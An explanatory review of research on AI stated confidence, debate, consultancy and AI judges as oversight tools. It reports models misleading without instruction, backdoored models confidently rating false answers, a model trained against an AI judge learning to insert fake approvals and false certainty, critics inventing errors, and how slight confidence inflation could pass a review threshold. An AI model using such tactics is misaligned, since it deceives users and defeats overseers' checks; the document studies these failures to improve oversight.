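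A receiver who learned the pattern of this exaggeration could subtract $b$ and recover the truth, so the messages conveyed far more than they would in equilibrium. On a scale where 1 means the message reveals everything, they scored 0.82 at $b = 0.12$, compared with 0.18 in equilibrium. A constant addition to stated confidence would likewise leave discrimination intact. The model in the Confidence Game did more damage to discrimination by giving the same high report for easy and hard tasks.

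Models with reasoning could describe the equilibrium when the prompt told them how many ranges it had, but they never adopted it unprompted. But vagueness would have lost them money, because the simulated receiver had already learned to correct for their reports. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that their experiment can't show what models would do if vagueness earned them more.

A clearer test would record what a model intends to do before it sends a message. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does this with 18 models in simple two-player games. Each model chooses an action and then writes to the other player, and the researchers count a misrepresentation whenever the message contradicts the choice. The model is told to write a message but is not told to lie. A similar test of stated confidence could have a model first estimate its chance of being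 right, then advise a user in a setting where the model benefits if the user accepts the advice.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, come closer to measuring both sides of this comparison. They gave open-weight models scenarios that involved conflicting motives or pressure to mislead, and an AI monitor read each model's reasoning and answer and flagged deceptive responses. When the prompt simply asked for an answer, the monitor flagged 47% of Qwen3-32B's responses and 57% of GLM-4.7-Flash's on one set of scenarios, and 27% and 22% on another.

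For each response, the models also rated how likely it was to be correct (belief) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). Qwen and GLM reported more commitment than belief for deceptive responses, and more belief than commitment for other responses. When the same model assessed its answers in a new conversation, it still gave the deceptive ones lower belief ratings, with averages between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for other answers. In a separate test, human readers compared two deceptive answers, and 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

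Models can therefore mislead in an answer without being explicitly told to, and rate the same answer as probably false when asked separately. But they didn't inflate their stated belief. Even when a prompt told them to give a false answer and report the highest confidence they could justify, average belief in the deceptive answers barely changed, while commitment rose. For one model and set of scenarios, commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85 and belief fell from 0.07 to 0.05. In the Confidence Game, by contrast, the model's payoff depended on the confidence figure itself.

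An overseer could use this candour by opening a separate conversation, where the model has less reason to defend its answer, and asking it to rate the chance that the answer is correct. A low rating wouldn't prove that the model misled on purpose, since it may have found a mistake when it reviewed the answer. The model may also give a high rating to a wrong answer. Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as about 85% likely to be correct, so asking for a rating would not have exposed the errors.

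## Does debate expose false certainty or reward it?

A model that checks its own answer may approve a false one. Debate has a second model do the checking and rewards it for finding faults. In most experiments with human judges, debate has produced more accurate verdicts and less overconfident judges than consultancy. But a debater wins by persuading the judge, so one that admits doubt may lose to one that doesn't. How much a debater's stated confidence affects the verdict is still unknown.

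### What an opponent can and can't attack

Irving, Christiano and Amodei based debate on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Suppose a debater claims to be 95% sure that the narrator of a story is lying. The opponent has read the same story and can point out that the claim depends on one ambiguous sentence. In a consultancy, the judge would have to think of that objection without help. An opponent therefore raises $d$, the chance that the listener discovers an error, and does so before the verdict.

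An opponent's failure to object is also informative. Michael and colleagues suggest in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that a claim is more reliable when an equally well-informed opponent can't refute it.

A judge can also check two debaters' stated confidence against each other, which isn't possible with a single consultant. If one debater states 95% confidence and the other 75%, the figures add up to 170% for two answers that can't both be right, so the judge knows that at least one debater is exaggerating, but not which one.

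The case against debate starts with the debaters' incentives. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, with no credit for calibration. If judges favor the more confident debater, such a score indirectly rewards confidence. A debater who says "75%" also gives the opponent a concession to quote, and a debater assigned to the wrong answer can't report its true confidence without conceding.

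Overconfidence is also harder to refute than a factual error. An opponent can refute "the narrator is honest" by quoting a passage from the story that contradicts it. To refute "I am 95% sure", the opponent has to argue that the evidence is too weak to justify the figure, and the judge has to follow that argument.

Whether debate rewards false certainty matters for proposals to use debate in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) depends on the claim that a system that performs well in debate is mostly honest. That claim becomes harder to defend if false certainty wins debates.

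### A worked example

Suppose the arguments alone would lead a judge to give the honest side a 70% chance of being right. The judge also takes account of how sure each debater sounds, by adding a fraction $w$ of the difference between their stated confidences, measured in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + w\left[\ln\frac{c_H}{1-c_H} - \ln\frac{c_F}{1-c_F}\right]$$

Here $q$ is the judge's probability from the arguments alone, $P$ is the final probability, and $c_H$ and $c_F$ are the confidences stated by the honest and the false side. With $w = 0.5$, an honest 75% and a false 95% give

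$$0.847 + 0.5 \times (1.099 - 2.944) = -0.076$$

which corresponds to a probability of 48%. The judge now slightly favours the wrong answer, although the honest side had the better arguments. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Honest side states | False side states | $w$ | Judge's probability for the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ignores stated confidence | 75% | 95% | 0 | 70% |
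| Judge takes both figures at face value | 75% | 95% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Honest side persuades the judge to give the figures half as much weight | 75% | 95% | 0.25 | 60% |
| Honest side exaggerates too | 95% | 95% | 0.5 | 70% |
| Both sides report honestly | 75% | 25% | 0.5 | 88% |
| Consultancy with a false consultant | – | 95% | 0.5 | 35% |

Both arguments about debate hold in this example. The judge does better in debate than with the false consultant (48% against 35%), even if the honest debater never challenges the 95%. The 35% figure is also generous, because it assumes that a judge who heard only the false side would still start at 70% for the right answer. But the judge would do even better by ignoring stated confidence.

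The honest debater can overcome the disadvantage by attacking the opponent's false claim of confidence or by copying it. Copying is easier and works no matter how little the judge understands. When both sides state 95%, their exaggerations cancel out and the judge decides on the arguments. This doesn't mislead the judge, but it removes the information that would have raised the probability to 88%.

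Debate is most vulnerable when only one side exaggerates. If a developer trained one model to be calibrated and had it debate a model without that training, the calibrated model would be at a disadvantage. If training rewards both debaters for winning, both should learn to sound certain. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) similarly describes judge hacking as the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters.

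The value of $w$ in this example is invented. The honest side keeps its lead if $w$ is below 0.46; otherwise the false side ties or leads.

### Human judges in debate and consultancy

Three experiments compared debate with consultancy using human judges. In both, researchers told the AI or human experts which answer to defend, so a consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. The 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, took turns as judges and as debaters or consultants. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software verified. In other sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants.

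In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 with help from GPT-4o. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested 507 participants across five conditions, using Claude Opus 4.5 and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

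| Experiment | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

Debate had a clear advantage in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, and a barely significant one with the human experts (p = 0.04). GPT-4's debates probably failed to help because it was a poor opponent. Judges rated it much lower than human debaters for engaging with the other side's arguments, and 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also worse at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful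 Answers* (2024) did find that AI debates helped human judges more than AI consultancy.

Carro and colleagues' result is weaker than it looks. Accuracy rose significantly in the debate group, but that group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and some of the gain could be regression to the mean. The published percentages imply that the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group 80. Their final accuracies differ by about nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight.

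None of these comparisons isolates the effect of challenging false certainty, because adding an opponent also guarantees that somebody argues for the right answer. A judge in a consultancy hears that case only half the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed mistaken verdicts and found that the most common problem in consultancies was that the judge couldn't get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant (52%). In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence (46%). They attributed only 8% of the mistakes in either protocol to rhetoric and style, which would include an assertive tone, but a transcript may not show that tone swayed the judge.

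Michael and colleagues didn't tell judges to penalize lying heavily, but found that they usually decided strongly against a debater caught in an obvious lie. An exaggerated confidence figure is rarely that obvious. These judges also learned the right answer after every session, so they had a chance to find out which kinds of claims to distrust.

### How sure the judges became

Debate could also protect judges by making them less sure of their verdicts. A judge who is still uncertain can ask for more evidence or pass the case to someone else.

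With human experts, the judges' calibration error was 0.11 after debates and 0.17 after consultancies. With GPT-4, it was about the same in both (0.16 and 0.17). Rahman and colleagues found a larger difference, with a Brier score of 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge with no information who stated 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

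Consultancy also made some judges more confident in wrong answers. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points in consultancy and 10 in debate. The difference was not significant among the sceptical judges.

A lone AI can also overturn correct beliefs. When judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, 51% switched to the wrong one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a setting close to consultancy, where participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. An AI that was wrong every time still persuaded people in 48% of conversations if they got no feedback, compared with 21% if they learned the right answer each time.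 The researchers didn't vary the AI's stated confidence, but the result shows that people may learn little about an adviser from its arguments alone.

An opponent may help simply by making disagreement visible. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received advice from several AI models. Their confidence rose when the models agreed and fell when they disagreed. The drop in confidence is useful when a single adviser would have been wrong, but an opponent also makes people doubt right answers.

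Debate doesn't remove overconfidence. When judges in the human debates were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time, and Rahman and colleagues found that in both protocols, overconfidence was worst when confidence was above 80%. But judges' confidence was still informative. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts that people gave after reading a debate, before any group discussion. These were 61% accurate overall, but the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, just over a quarter of the total, were 75% accurate.

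### Rhetoric in front of an opponent

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks work in debates. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

- anchoring, which gives undue weight to early information
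- logical fallacies
- professional-sounding jargon
- greater length, including an extra supporting reason

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story.

Across all four methods, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual methods ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant. The result makes it more plausible that a confident manner could sway a debate's judge, but it gives no estimate of how much, because stated certainty was not among the methods.

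Liu and colleagues also rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent never pointed out a fallacy or translated the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that hearing two sides isn't enough to make judges reliably resist rhetoric. The main argument for debate is that a good opponent could expose that rhetoric, which the experiment doesn't test.

The researchers showed each debate to six AI models and kept it only if the rewriting changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and no model's verdict in the opposite direction. The average trick of this kind probably works less well than the ones they kept. But training would also select for whatever moves the judge.

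Recognising the manipulation may have helped participants resist it. Those who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. However, participants were asked which side was manipulated only after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Only 30% identified the manipulated side, which suggests that an opponent who pointed out the manipulation would have told most participants something they had missed.

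Adding more judges does not necessarily correct for a debater's false confidence. Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can steer their arguments towards a judge's systematic errors, and that juries help only if the jurors' errors are fairly independent. When jurors share a bias, combining their votes can strengthen it. Many people at first believe the more confident of two speakers, so jurors are likely to share this error.

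### Debaters who become surer

A debater may exaggerate without intending to mislead anyone. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate policy questions over three rounds, with 60 debates in each of four settings. After each speech, the model that gave it stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so calibrated bets would average 50% across the two sides.

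| Setting | Average bet at the start | Average bet at the end | Debates in which both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Two copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Two copies, each shown the other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

The models' confidence rose in every setting even though they were reading their opponents' objections, so those objections evidently did not correct their overconfidence. Because a debater is unlikely to withdraw an overconfident claim, debate can expose false certainty only if the judge notices it.

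The bets were private except in the last setting, where only the two debaters saw them, so the rise can't be an attempt to impress a judge. Making the bets public hardly changed them. The models sometimes bet a different amount from the one their private reasoning supported, and Prasad and Nguyen suggest that some did so strategically when the bets were public. But where the reasoning contained a number, the bet failed to match it only slightly more often with public bets (20.4% of cases) than with private ones (17.6%).

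These figures measure confidence in winning, not in being right, and policy questions have no agreed answer. A model could give itself a high chance of winning with a case it would rate as false. The study also didn't measure whether the speeches became more assertive as the bets rose. The overconfidence depended partly on the prompt. When the researchers told models to consider why the opponent might win, average confidence rose only from 67% to 70% over the debate.

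Discussion without an opponent can be worse than debate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that when AI agents discussed problems together, their confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. In the most extreme case, a model's stated confidence averaged 98% on a set of arithmetic problems, but only 14% of its answers were right. The agents were trying to agree, so none of them gained by challenging another's confidence.

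### The missing experiment

Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no experiment that varied only a debater's or consultant's stated confidence. Existing studies change the whole protocol, change other features of the rhetoric, or measure confidence that no judge sees. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI persuaders hedged less than human ones and suggested this as one reason for their success, but the AI messages were also longer and more complex.

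*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, though it had no opposing debater. In it, 304 people rated factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, read an AI's response, and could then revise their ratings. Each response had hedged, neutral and highly confident versions with the same content. On average, people moved 10.6 points towards the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after a highly confident one. They were also more likely to change sides after a neutral response than after a hedged one, but not significantly more likely to do so after a highly confident response than after a hedged one.

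If the same holds in debate, the main danger is that an honest debater hedges while its opponent states the wrong answer as fact. The opponent would gain nothing by also claiming to be certain, and without that claim the honest debater would have no explicit overconfidence to attack. But the AI in this experiment was always right about the facts, nobody challenged it, and it expressed confidence in words. A judge might react differently to numbers, such as 75% from one debater and 95% from the other.

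A direct test could run three otherwise identical versions of the same debates. In the first, neither side would state its confidence. In the second, the false side would state 95% and the honest side 75%, but the honest side would not challenge the 95%. In the third, it would. Comparing the first two versions would show how much false certainty helps the false side, and the third would show how much of that gain a challenge can remove. If false certainty cut the share of judges who backed the honest side from 70% to 60%, about 350 judges per version would be enough to detect the drop 80% of the time. A similar test of consultancy would need only the first two versions, without the honest side.

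## Are AI judges swayed by certainty, and do models learn to use it?

In the most direct test so far, AI judges lowered their scores for answers that expressed doubt, even correct ones, but did not raise them for claims of certainty. A model trained against a weaker AI judge can learn to state wrong answers confidently. It learns cruder tricks at the same time, so nobody knows how much the false confidence helps it fool the judge.

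### Hedged and confident answers in front of an AI judge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that changes how sure an answer sounds while keeping its content the same. The researchers took 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 or Microsoft's New Bing, and had GPT-4o produce two more versions of each, one with a booster, such as "I am confident that", and one with a hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but". The phrases were the 20 most common of each kind in language models' output. Five AI judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was correct.

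The table shows how often the judges accepted GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | With booster | With hedge | Wrong answers accepted: plain | With booster | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95% | 90% | 48% | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 83% | 78% | 77% | 15% | 9% | 10% |
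| GPT-4-turbo | 92% | 91% | 89% | 13% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 74% | 18% | 17% | 11% |

Every judge accepted fewer answers when they contained a hedge, whether the answers were right or wrong. Boosters didn't raise acceptance of right or wrong answers. The paper describes GPT-4-turbo as an exception that preferred answers with markers, but the paper's main results appear to swap that judge's figures for right and wrong answers. The figures shown here come from the separate results for the two question sets, and they fit the general pattern.

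The judges had a reference answer, so they could have ignored the wording. But some of the hedges do more than express doubt. "Seems unlikely" made up 7% of the hedges, and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" another 10%. A judge could reasonably refuse credit for an answer described as unlikely.

In a second part of the benchmark, which is closer to debate, the judge chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction without seeing a reference answer. When the right response contained a hedge and the wrong one a booster, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77% to 52%, and GPT-4o's from 93% to 90%. Both judges did slightly worse (47% and 88%) when the right response was still hedged but the wrong one was a plain statement. When the right response was plain, adding a booster to the wrong one helped the judges reject it. Zhou and colleagues found that a reward model had the same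 order of preference, ranking plain statements first, boosted ones second and hedged ones last.

A judge like this would train a model to stop hedging. GPT-4o accepted about 81% of all GPT-4's answers when they were stated plainly and 64% when they were hedged. Under the RLHF formula with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, this reward gap of 0.17 would multiply the odds of a plain answer by about 30, so a model that hedged half its answers before training would hedge about 3% afterwards. The same judge would not reward the model for adding "I am certain".

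The bias can also distort comparisons between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's outputs beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 59% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's outputs cut its win rate to 23%. Warning judges that such wording might be deceptive, or asking them to reason first, reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Why the human judges barely moved

The EMBER researchers also gave 100 of the question-and-answer items to nine people, three for each wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. With about 300 verdicts per wording, the test could have missed a five-point drop, but probably not a ten-point one, which is roughly how far GPT-4o's accuracy fell across the whole question set.

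These people had an answer key. Their instructions were to decide whether the candidate answer agreed with the "golden answer", with a recommended time of 40 seconds to a minute per question. How sure the answer sounded was irrelevant to that task. The AI judges had the same key, so the comparison shows that they were more easily distracted than the people. It doesn't show that people resist confident wording when they have no key, and human annotators who had to find errors for themselves missed more of them in assertive text.

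### Are newer judges more robust?

The judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier, and searches in late 2026 found no repeat of the test on newer judges. The closest recent evidence comes from *One Bias After Another*, which found that current reward models still tend to score a wrong answer higher when it is stated directly than when it is hedged.

Tests of other biases suggest that newer judges have improved only partly. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges and found that more accurate ones were less affected by the order of two answers. Swapping the order still changed about 15% of verdicts by MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve bias tests on five judges from 2026. The median judge changed an average of 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would produce, compared with 8.7 for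 GPT-4o and 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. These averages can't show how the judges treat certainty.

A judge's explanation may not reveal that stated certainty influenced its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers attached false source labels to the texts that judges compared. The judges preferred text labelled as expert to text labelled as human, and text labelled as human to text labelled as AI. Their explanations never mentioned the labels. If stated certainty works the same way, an overseer who audits the explanations would find only reasons about content, even when tone had affected the verdict.

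### Persuasive falsehoods and the judge's own confidence

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) measured how confident AI judges were when they chose a false answer. The study used questions from TruthfulQA and five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One copy of a model explained the right answer neutrally. Another was instructed to defend a false answer forcefully and emotionally, without showing doubt. A third copy chose between the two answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

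The simplest measure of the harm is the share of questions on which the judge chooses the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna weighted each choice by the judge's confidence:

$$\text{CW-POR} = \frac{\sum_i m_i c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

CW-POR stands for confidence-weighted persuasion override rate. Here $m_i$ is 1 if the judge chose the false answer on question $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the judge's confidence, which is its rescaled rating multiplied by a figure based on token probabilities. Suppose a judge chooses the false answer on three questions out of ten. If its confidence is 0.9 on those three and 0.6 on the others, the weighted rate is 39%, compared with 22% if the two confidence levels are swapped.

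The judges were usually less confident when they chose the false answer, so low confidence was still some sign of an error. But Phi-4, one of the two largest models, stated fairly high confidence even when it was wrong. Most judges did best when both answers were limited to 90 to 120 words, and some did worse when the limit was higher.

These results measure the effect of persuasion as a whole, because the false side's prompt combined certainty with force and emotion. No version of the experiment had the false side write neutrally. Many of TruthfulQA's false answers are common misconceptions, so a judge might have chosen some of them without any persuasion. The neutral side also couldn't reply, so the experiment left out the part of debate that is supposed to expose false certainty.

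### When the consultant picks the answer

Outside experiments, an AI that people consult normally argues for the answer it considers best, not an assigned one. Kenton and colleagues approximated this with open consultancy, keeping only sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave when asked directly. The consultant was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. In open debate, one debater likewise argued for its preferred answer, and an opponent argued for the other.

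The judges were the same model as the consultant or weaker ones. The consultant convinced them about equally whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judges agreed with the model's choice less often than in open consultancy, and they did slightly worse when the choice was right and much better when it was wrong.

An invented example shows why this matters for training even where average accuracy is similar. Suppose the model chooses correctly 84% of the time.

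| | Judge accepts right choices | Judge accepts wrong choices | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultancy | 90% | 90% | 77% |
| Open debate | 85% | 60% | 78% |

The two protocols, consultancy and debate, give almost the same accuracy. But in consultancy the model scores as much for a wrong answer as for a right one, so training on these verdicts does not reward it for improving. In debate, a right answer scores 25 points more than a wrong one.

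Kenton and colleagues found that the consultant's arguments alone did little to help judges tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The consultant may have sounded equally sure of both, but the study didn't vary or measure its stated confidence. The judges may also have been too weak to follow the arguments.

### Testimony or a claim to check

A judge can treat a critic's opinion as testimony, which is only as good as the critic's reliability, or as a claim to check, such as "this program fails when the input is an empty list". Stated confidence matters much more when the judge treats the opinion as testimony. If the judge checks the empty-list case and the program works, the critic's certainty no longer matters.

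Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed solution, so nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by accepting every solution.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
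|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |

A stronger debater did not always help the judge. In each of the first two pairings, the debater's solve rate was about nine percentage points higher than the judge's, but only the first judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims, but they treat this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

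Where debate worked, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. The critics gave the judges something specific to test, such as an input on which the program failed. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique would have been enough.

A judge that can check an AI agent's work may still trust false testimony over what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that could use tools to inspect an agent's work. In one example, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the agent because a false note attributed to an expert said there was a problem. Without the note, the judge passed the same work. The note relied on an expert's authority and didn't state a level of confidence.

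### What a model learns from a weaker judge

Most of these experiments used models that had no chance to adapt to the judge. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge's verdicts are the reward, so a model can learn to use whatever sways the judge. Early attempts to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report a significant improvement from training.

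In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind researchers trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics over a long run, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

When the model wrote solutions with no opponent, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined. It had learned to exploit the judge, most often by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions less than a third of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

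The model also learned to claim false certainty. The researchers list "authoritative language" among its tactics and publish an example. In the problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile and has typed letter 8 by lunchtime. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The model assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch, and answered 128. But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon or already be finished, so the correct answer is 704. The model's solution includes invented approvals from the opponent and the judge, followed by "Confident. I'm right. Easy derivation. 128 is correct." The judge repeated the faulty argument and accepted the answer, despite instructions to ignore persuasive language.

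This is the clearest published example of false certainty as a learned tactic, but it doesn't show that the certainty persuaded the judge. The researchers didn't count how often it appeared or test whether the judge would still accept the answer without it, and the fake approvals may have been the main reason the judge accepted the answer. The researchers also didn't measure the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, so the miscalibration could be either trained-in or strategic. The solution does mention being "rewarded", which could suggest strategy, but the model's prompt used the same word.

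Such tactics probably transfer easily between problems. When an answer checker supplied the reward, the model got much more reward on problems it had trained on than on new ones. The gap was smaller with the AI judge. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. A confident tone is an obvious candidate for a tactic that transfers, since a model can use it without understanding the problem.

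Showing the judge two solutions side by side didn't help, and the model learned to exploit it faster. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level, compared with the 77% reached by training with the answer checker. The model still took shortcuts in its solutions, but the researchers no longer saw the fake approvals or the authoritative language late in training.

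### What the critic learns

The critic received whatever reward the solver didn't, so it gained by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Once the solver is right 75% of the time, a critic that objects only to wrong solutions can win at most 25% of the time. To win more, it has to persuade the judge of errors that don't exist, and the incentive to do so grows as the solver improves.

The first exploit the researchers saw was length. Without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, critics began to use bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated.

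Over training, critics also went from often conceding that a solution was right to rarely doing so, even when their prompt told them to confirm correct solutions. An objection from a critic that nearly always objects is weak evidence that the solution is wrong. In two published examples, one with a wrong solution and one with a correct one, the critic opens by declaring the solution wrong and claiming a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its prompt. The judge reached the correct verdict in both because it worked through the mathematics.

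A judge that couldn't check critiques was much easier to fool. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. Critics then relied mostly on what the paper calls "audacious bluffs". They made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and used capital letters for emphasis. The result fits Elasky and colleagues' distinction, since a judge that can't check a critique can only take it as testimony. But weakening the judge also made it worse at mathematics in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

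Letting the solver rebut the critic raised the accuracy from training against the weakened judge almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The solver's replies became more aggressive, with capital letters and accusations against the critic. With the normal judge, rebuttals made no difference, as Elasky and colleagues also found.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses a concurrent experiment with a less encouraging result. That experiment also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics against a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge by winning with spurious critiques. The DeepMind researchers point to differences in the set-up, since the other team used a smaller model and easier problems, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. In both experiments, critics asserted errors that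 weren't there, but neither result shows whether explicit claims of certainty made those assertions more convincing.

In a further experiment, the DeepMind researchers used the known answers to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether by defending a solution or attacking it. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. The model could therefore tell many right solutions from wrong ones, but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

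## What happens when confidence decides what humans review?

In AI-assisted review, an organisation can show reviewers the AI's confidence next to its verdict, or use that confidence to decide which cases a person sees at all. In one large experiment, routing cases by confidence produced more accurate fact-checks than either people or the AI did alone. But when the AI is confident and wrong, its verdict goes through without a person checking it.

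### Why organisations route work by confidence

AI models can produce work faster than people can check it. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. One developer in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) complained, "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available."

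A simple router compares the AI's confidence with a threshold. The organisation accepts the AI's verdict if confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise a person decides. The chance $d$ that somebody discovers an error then depends directly on confidence. Sah and colleagues found that people tend to check confident advisers least, and a router goes further by removing all checks above the threshold.

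An AI that gains from having its answers accepted only needs to report confidence above the router's threshold, so a small exaggeration can be enough. If the threshold is 0.62, reporting 0.65 on a case that deserves 0.55 works as well as reporting 0.99 and is harder to notice.

### Routing in the fact-checking experiment

The best evidence on routing comes from the Google DeepMind experiment by Jain and colleagues. An AI fact-checker and human raters judged 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdicts. In the first wave, 475 online workers rated the sentences without help.

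| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI above 0.62 confidence, majority vote of raters otherwise | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations | 91.3% |

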